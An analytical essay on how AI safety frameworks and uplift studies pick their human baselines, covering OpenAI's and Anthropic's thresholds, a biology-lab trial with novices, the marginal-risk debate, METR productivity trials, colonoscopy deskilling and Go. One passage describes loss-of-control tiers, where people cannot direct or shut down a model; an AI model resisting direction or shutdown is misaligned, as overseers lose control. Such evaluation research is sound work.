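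Because the comparison is always with the tools of 2021, a new model can reach High even if it helps novices no more than the models people already have. If last year's model gave novices meaningful help by that standard, an equally helpful model this year does too.

OpenAI also uses 2021 as an example in its test for whether to track a danger. The danger must be "net new", which means that without frontier AI, people couldn't bring about the outcome using existing tools, "e.g., available as of 2021". The test considers the scale of the outcome, its cost and who is trying to achieve it, so a weapon that a government laboratory could already make can still be net new if a novice couldn't make it.

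The thresholds for AI research use a later baseline. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". These researchers already had ChatGPT and coding assistants by 2024, so their baseline presumably includes some AI help, and any speed-up they had gained by then doesn't count towards the threshold. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. As with other measures of research speed-up, part of the gain could come from extra computers.

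The cybersecurity thresholds do not specify a year. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to larger cyberattacks. It is unclear whether "existing" refers to 2025, when OpenAI wrote the threshold, or to the day of the test. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its model Astra was the first to meet this threshold.

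The Critical threshold for cybersecurity doesn't compare the model with people, but improving tools can still affect it by changing what counts as well protected. If defenders use AI to find and repair flaws, the well-protected systems of 2028 will be harder to break into than those of 2026, and a model as capable as Astra might no longer meet the threshold.

### Current frameworks

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, including a Californian law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The framework has three tiers for biological and chemical threats. The middle tier repeats the earlier wording, which compares a model with the tools of 2021. In the lowest tier, a model offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information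 or search engines", with no year given.

These descriptions can overlap. Suppose a new model gives a novice little more information than today's search engines do, because those engines now include AI answers. Compared with those engines, the model belongs in the lowest tier, but it belongs in the middle tier if novices with 2021 tools would have done much worse. OpenAI would presumably choose the middle tier, especially since it says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Adding "of 2021" to the lowest tier's description would remove the ambiguity.

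The same document compares AI with humans to set its tiers for loss of control, the danger that people become unable to direct a model or shut it down. A model reaches the middle tier when its impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on complex, sustained tasks, and the top tier when it is superior to "the most expert humans" on most complex projects. OpenAI doesn't specify which tools these experts have. If they can use the latest AI, the top tier's safeguards would come later.

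The baselines for these comparisons may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Two weeks later, the company was still using the April 2025 version to classify Astra.

Anthropic's thresholds show that the choice of people can matter as much as the choice of tools. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs". A state programme already has trained scientists and laboratories, so it might gain nothing from a model that explains basic techniques well, even if that model could greatly help a novice. A model that designs new weapons might help the programme but be no use to a novice who can't carry out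 the design.

The same revision split Anthropic's threshold for AI research in two. A model reaches the first level if it can fully automate entry-level research work, which is a test of replacement rather than uplift. It reaches the second if it can dramatically accelerate progress, which has to be judged against an earlier pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

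### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public test of uplift in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), used a reference close to OpenAI's. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

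The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. This group had search engines, online textbooks, scientific databases and video sites. They could read discussion forums but not post questions, and they couldn't ask for help by email or messaging. The researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 people had the same resources plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what an ordinary customer would get.

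Blocking AI left the internet group with tools close to those of 2021, but the web of 2025 had four more years of articles and videos, some of which AI had helped write. The participants could also use these resources only during sessions, whereas OpenAI's novice has unlimited access.

The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI users could plausibly have been anywhere from about a quarter as likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

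The trial was imprecise because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and superforecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures favour the AI group. Its success rate was higher on four of the five tasks, with the clearest gap on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is likely and a tripling is improbable, but AI may not help at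 all.

OpenAI's framework sets no number for "meaningful" assistance, so it is unclear whether a factor of 1.4 would meet its threshold. Hong and colleagues say that researchers haven't agreed on a number either.

Participants' opinions suggest that much of their help came from ordinary tools. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle equipment teaches things that text can't. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

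These results are for the models of mid-2025. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended, and much more capable models have since replaced it. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, so using the AI more may not have helped, but using it more skilfully might have. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Nor should the trial be cited as evidence that today's models give novices little help.

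### The dispute over marginal risk

The internet group had no AI, but a real novice in 2026 can choose among several AI systems. A developer may therefore want to know its new model's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond those existing systems. People disagree about how much weight marginal risk should have.

Under OpenAI's framework, the tools available in 2021 help determine whether a model needs strong safeguards, but a rival's current model can affect how strong those safeguards have to be. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

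The case for using marginal risk is that a company controls only its own decision. If novices can already get all the information a new model would provide from a rival's model that is free to download, withholding the new model protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. Comparing the new model with the tools of 2021 would make it look dangerous, even though releasing it would add no danger.

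Critics object that updating the baseline with each release hides the total increase in risk. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 attempts at some dangerous task succeed with older tools, and each of five successive models raises that number by 15%. After the fifth model, about 201 attempts would succeed, but each comparison with the previous model would show only a 15% increase.

| Best model available | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Increase over the previous row | Increase over older tools |
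|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | | |
| First | 115 | 15% | 15% |
| Second | 132 | 15% | 32% |
| Third | 152 | 15% | 52% |
| Fourth | 175 | 15% | 75% |
| Fifth | 201 | 15% | 101% |

If the threshold is a 50% increase, the third model crosses it when compared with the older tools. If each model is instead compared with the previous one, none crosses the threshold, even though the number of successes has doubled.

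A defender of the marginal-risk standard can accept this arithmetic and still deny that the fifth developer should be held responsible for the doubling. Withholding its model would prevent only 26 of the 101 extra successes. On this view, governments should deal with the total, because they can restrict dangerous materials or regulate all the developers at once.

The critic can reply that the other four developers could have made the same excuse as the fifth. If each had compared its model with the tools of 2021, the later models would have needed strong safeguards, and the total would have stayed lower. The earlier models also may not remain available. A company can withdraw or add safeguards to a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that people have downloaded. Treating both kinds as permanently available overstates the danger that would remain without the new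 model.

Each side seems right about a different case. Adding strong safeguards to a model may achieve little when an equally capable model without safeguards is free to download. But the argument from marginal risk is very weak when the earlier models are the developer's own, because the developer created the existing danger that it uses to excuse the new model. OpenAI's clause covers only systems from "another" developer, so OpenAI can't invoke it by pointing to its own earlier models.

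OpenAI's rule could still allow safeguards to weaken gradually across the industry. If several developers follow it with safeguards rated nine out of ten, and an outsider releases a similar model with safeguards rated three, the others could all drop to four and still be more protective than the outsider. The requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase is supposed to prevent this, but each developer might judge that its own reduction makes no meaningful difference, and the reductions could add up just as the releases do in the table.

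Small increases are also very hard to measure. At the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, a trial would need more than 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% relative improvement at the usual significance level. About 320 per group would be enough to detect a doubling. If each new model raised the success rate by 15%, five trials of realistic size, each comparing a new model with the last, could easily find "no significant difference" every time while the success rate doubled. A benchmark could measure small differences between models more cheaply, but models with good benchmark scores didn't clearly help the novices in the laboratory.

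### Testing with three groups

A trial can measure both kinds of uplift if it has three groups: one with older tools, one that also has the best AI already available, and one that also has the new model. Suppose 10% of the first group succeed, 18% of the second and 20% of the third. The new model doubles the success rate relative to older tools and raises it by about 11% relative to existing AI. If a developer published only the second figure, the report would be accurate, but readers would not learn that the success rate had doubled relative to older tools.

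The three-group design costs more, and the first group will become harder to assemble as fewer people are used to working without AI. A developer could save money by reusing an old result for that group if the tasks, the kind of participant and the time limit stay the same.

Reports therefore have to describe those conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks reports to state participants' time and resources, describe who the participants were and how the testers recruited them, and list any differences between the human test and the AI's. A report with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. The standard also asks reports to state what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, which makes it harder for a developer to choose the more convenient reference after seeing the scores. It is mainly for benchmarks, with preliminary guidance on uplift studies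 in an appendix, and it covers the quality of reports, not of the tests themselves.

Uplift studies need to account for time, because AI may make people faster without enabling them to do anything new. In the laboratory trial, people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. If everyone would eventually succeed with or without AI, a two-week trial could show a large uplift and a six-month trial none. Which trial is the better guide to the risk depends on how long an attacker can work before someone notices.

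## How AI changes what people can do without it

A test in which some participants work without AI depends on finding people who are willing to do so and still good at it. As AI spreads, fewer people may be willing, and those who are may have become better or worse at working unaided.

### Developers who wouldn't give up AI

The clearest evidence about willingness comes from two METR trials with programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which 16 developers earned $150 an hour working on projects they knew well. Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that job. Developers allowed to use AI mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI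 built in. Even without AI, they had their ordinary software and search engines, so they were equipped humans rather than unaided ones.

In a study of 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. If the study had not included tasks done without AI, the researchers would have had only these mistaken estimates.

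METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Trial and developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

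The later results suggest that AI had begun to save time, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said that working the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber.

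### How missing tasks distort the result

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would save no time on six of them and halve the time on the other four. The average time per task would fall from 2 hours to 1.6, a saving of 20%.

The developer has a good idea of which four tasks AI would speed up. If she submits them, she may have to do them by hand, depending on the coin flip, so she leaves them off her list. The trial then covers only the six tasks on which AI makes no difference, and finds no saving. If she holds back only two of the four, it finds a saving of 12.5%. Developers who refuse to take part also lower the measured saving, because they tend to be the ones who expect the most from AI.

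After random assignment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up mainly on tasks that turn out to be long, the remaining no-AI tasks look quick, and AI again seems less useful than it is. This distorts the comparison more than holding tasks back does, because abandoning tasks in only one group makes the two groups less alike. A task that nobody submits is missing from both groups, so the result is still correct for the tasks that remain.

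Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to report their time, because they often did unrelated work while waiting. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped.

METR cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have contributed to the missing tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. The 18 extra hours would have earned $2,700 at the old rate but only $900 at the new one. METR thinks developers' rising expectations of AI mattered more than pay, but both changed between the trials, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

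Some developers had held tasks back from the first trial, even though it paid $150 an hour. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not wanting to risk being assigned "no AI" on tasks that seemed important or daunting. The 19% slowdown may therefore somewhat understate how useful AI was in early 2025.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates how much the missing tasks could matter. In METR's published data, AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour. The developer who benefited most saved about 25%. If half of all tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled these favourable cases, the overall saving would be about 20%. These assumptions deliberately favour AI, but the calculation can't account for tasks unlike any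 in the data, such as one that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2.

### What METR has tried since

METR proposed six other ways to study the question. One was to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, so that more people would accept the rules. Another was to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who rely on AI would be even less likely to join, and the trial would be less likely to detect an effect. The other four were fixed tasks, questionnaires, records of how people use AI in their ordinary work, and tests of AI agents working alone.

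METR has since tried several of these. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was phrased. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For instance, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even though the project hardly needs one.

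These figures are hard to trust without a control group. Respondents thought AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group.

To put an upper limit on the productivity gain, METR has also analysed 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using Claude Code, according to METR's *Notes*. Its pilot used a fixed task to compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. Nobody has to work without AI in this design, which makes recruitment easier but also means METR can't use the pilot to measure what people do without it.

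### Doctors with the AI switched off

People who are willing to work without AI may have become worse at doing so. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced this software. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% interval for this six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

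The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Perhaps the doctors tended to use the AI for patients at higher risk, which would have left fewer adenomas to find in the others. The season or a gradual trend could also have contributed. The drop remained after statistical adjustment for other factors, but adjustment can only account for differences that the researchers recorded.

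A later trial in Norway found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

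| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. They seemed to keep some of the improvement afterwards, but that lasting gain largely disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting improvement or decline.

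Among the experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted odds ratio in the Polish study was 0.69. The Norwegian result is consistent with a small decline but probably not with one as large as in Poland, though the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

Pedersen and colleagues think that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the examinations without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who is used to having the software mark suspicious spots may search less carefully when it is off, then search carefully again once it is gone for good. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without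 it.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced. But doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The evidence for a temporary lapse is suggestive, and there is little sign so far of a permanent loss of skill.

### Go players after AlphaGo

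Studying with AI seems to have made professional players of the board game Go better at playing without it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Until then, professionals had learned new strategies by reviewing top players' games and discussing them with each other, according to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020). From October 2017 they could also consult open-source programs such as Leela Zero.

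Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to estimate the player's chance of winning after the best available move and after the move the player chose. The score for each move is

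100 − (chance of winning after the best move − chance after the player's move),

with both chances in percentage points. If the best move gives a 55% chance and the player's move gives 52%, the score is 97.

Scores changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. After superhuman programs appeared, the average score for a familiar move was about 0.6 points higher. The study covers the first 60 moves of each game, and each player makes 30 of them. Against an opponent who hadn't improved, 30 gains of 0.6 points could raise a player's chance of winning by about 18 percentage points.

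Shin and colleagues also examined the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. Before AI, these novel moves scored about 0.6 points lower than familiar ones. Afterwards the gap was about 0.1 points, and players left known sequences earlier in the game.

Memorising the programs' recommended moves is the simplest rival explanation, but it probably doesn't account for all of the players' improvement. Players did imitate some of these moves, especially in the first 50 moves of a game, according to *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022). But Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement when they excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's. Players also improved in two situations where memorised sequences would be of little use: between moves 21 and 50, by which time 99% of games had reached a new sequence, and when replying to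 an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommended line.

A second worry is that KataGo may favour players who trained with similar programs, as Rybka may have favoured chess teams that used its earlier versions. Excluding exact matches doesn't fully remove this problem, because a player could learn a program's general style. Still, KataGo is so much stronger than people that the moves it rates higher are usually better.

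The study also has no control group, since every professional could learn from AI at about the same time. But Shin and colleagues accounted for changes in who was playing, and the quality of play had barely changed for 66 years, so it is unlikely that the rise began when AI arrived by coincidence. They are more cautious about whether AI improved play by encouraging novelty or in some other way.

Two small studies suggest that learning from AI can improve people's later performance. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tested four chess grandmasters on puzzles before and after they studied ideas from AlphaZero, another DeepMind program. All four improved, one from 0% to 42% and another from 38% to 44%, though the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and a "correct" answer meant AlphaZero's own move. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*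 (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures in later colonoscopies by doctors who trained with AI. The comparison included only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

Go players study with AI to prepare for games they will play without it. A doctor who leaves the AI on doesn't have that reason to learn from it, which may be why the Norwegian doctors kept little of what they gained.

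### Passing a baseline that has moved

If people get worse at a task, an AI can surpass them without improving. Suppose a machine could perform colonoscopies alone and found adenomas in 25% of examinations. If its patients were similar, it would have done worse than the Polish doctors did before they had AI (28.4%), but better than the same doctors did working without AI a few months later (22.4%).

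The reverse can happen too. A Go program that was exactly as strong as the professionals of 2015 would probably lose to those of 2021. Someone who ran the match only in 2021 would conclude that the program had never reached professional level.

More often, both the AI and the people it is compared with change. Suppose a new AI for the insurance company scores 70 when handlers with ordinary software score 74. Five years later, its successor scores 73, and the handlers, whose skills have declined, score 70. The AI has gone from four points behind to three points ahead. Three points of that seven-point change come from the better AI and four from the handlers' decline. The successor still scores one point below the handlers' original 74.

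People's unwillingness to work without AI can bias the unaided baseline in either direction. Those who refuse may be the ones whose skills have faded most, in which case the volunteers' scores would overstate what people in general can do without it. Volunteers may also put in little effort because they resent working without AI, which would lower their scores. A tester can't tell from the scores alone which effect is larger.

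### Recordings of past performance

One remedy is to compare AI with a record of what people did before they had it. Go is nearly ideal for this because a game record shows exactly which positions a player faced and which moves they chose. Shin and colleagues could grade moves from 1950 and 2021 with the same program, and anyone can give a new program the same positions.

Other work leaves a less complete record. A tester can use a colonoscopy video to check whether an AI spots a growth that the doctor missed. But the AI can't find a growth that the doctor never pointed the camera at, and the tester can't tell from the video how well the AI would have steered the camera.

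In programming, METR has published the data from its first trial, and the developers recorded their screens as they worked. A tester could give a new AI the same tasks and the code as it stood in early 2025. But these were public projects, so the AI may have seen the developers' solutions in training. Records of private tasks avoid this problem, but even they go out of date, because the tasks that programmers did in 2025 may be a small part of the job by 2030.

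### People who learned before AI

A tester could instead recruit people who trained before AI was available. This is still easy in programming, where respondents to METR's survey had been programming for 12 years on average but using AI to program for only 19 months.

The Polish study suggests that early training may not be enough to preserve unaided skill. Its doctors were experienced before the software arrived, yet their detection rate without AI fell within months. If AI caused the drop, a tester would need people who trained without AI and have avoided it since. Such people are becoming rare and may be unusual in other ways, such as doing work that AI handles badly or disliking new tools.

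They will also get older, which makes them harder to compare with people who trained recently. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found more polyps than the experienced ones before either group had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the less experienced doctors may have looked more carefully or overestimated the polyps' size. A tester who compared veterans with newcomers could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of AI.

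### Paying people to go without

Higher pay should bring back some of the people and tasks that METR lost, and its survey gives a rough idea of how much more would be needed. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. If a tester offered that much extra, about half of the respondents would presumably still refuse, and they would be the ones who value AI most. Some respondents valued the tools at more than their entire salary. These answers were hypothetical, so METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month to make people answer more carefully.

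Pay can persuade people to take part, but it doesn't restore lost habits. A programmer who spends one well-paid day without AI may still be slower than she would be after a month of practice. A better control group would work without AI for several weeks before the test, as the Norwegian doctors did in their last phase. That would multiply the cost, since the tester would have to pay for weeks of work to measure a few hours of it. It would also measure what people can do without AI once they have had time to readjust, rather than what would happen if they lost it overnight in an outage.

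An employer can sometimes get a control group more easily by introducing AI in phases. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) list this as one option in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, for which they interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift trials. If a company gives an assistant to its departments one at a time, in random order, the staff still waiting form a control group, and nobody has to be persuaded to give anything up. This works only while the assistant is new, and some of the waiting staff may use their own chatbots in the meantime. Paskov and colleagues warn that everyday AI use makes this contamination hard to prevent.

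None of these methods can recover a baseline that nobody measured in time. People who can work well without AI will probably be harder to find in five years than they are now. A tester who expects to need them then would do better to pay them to do the tasks now, record how they work, and keep the tasks private.
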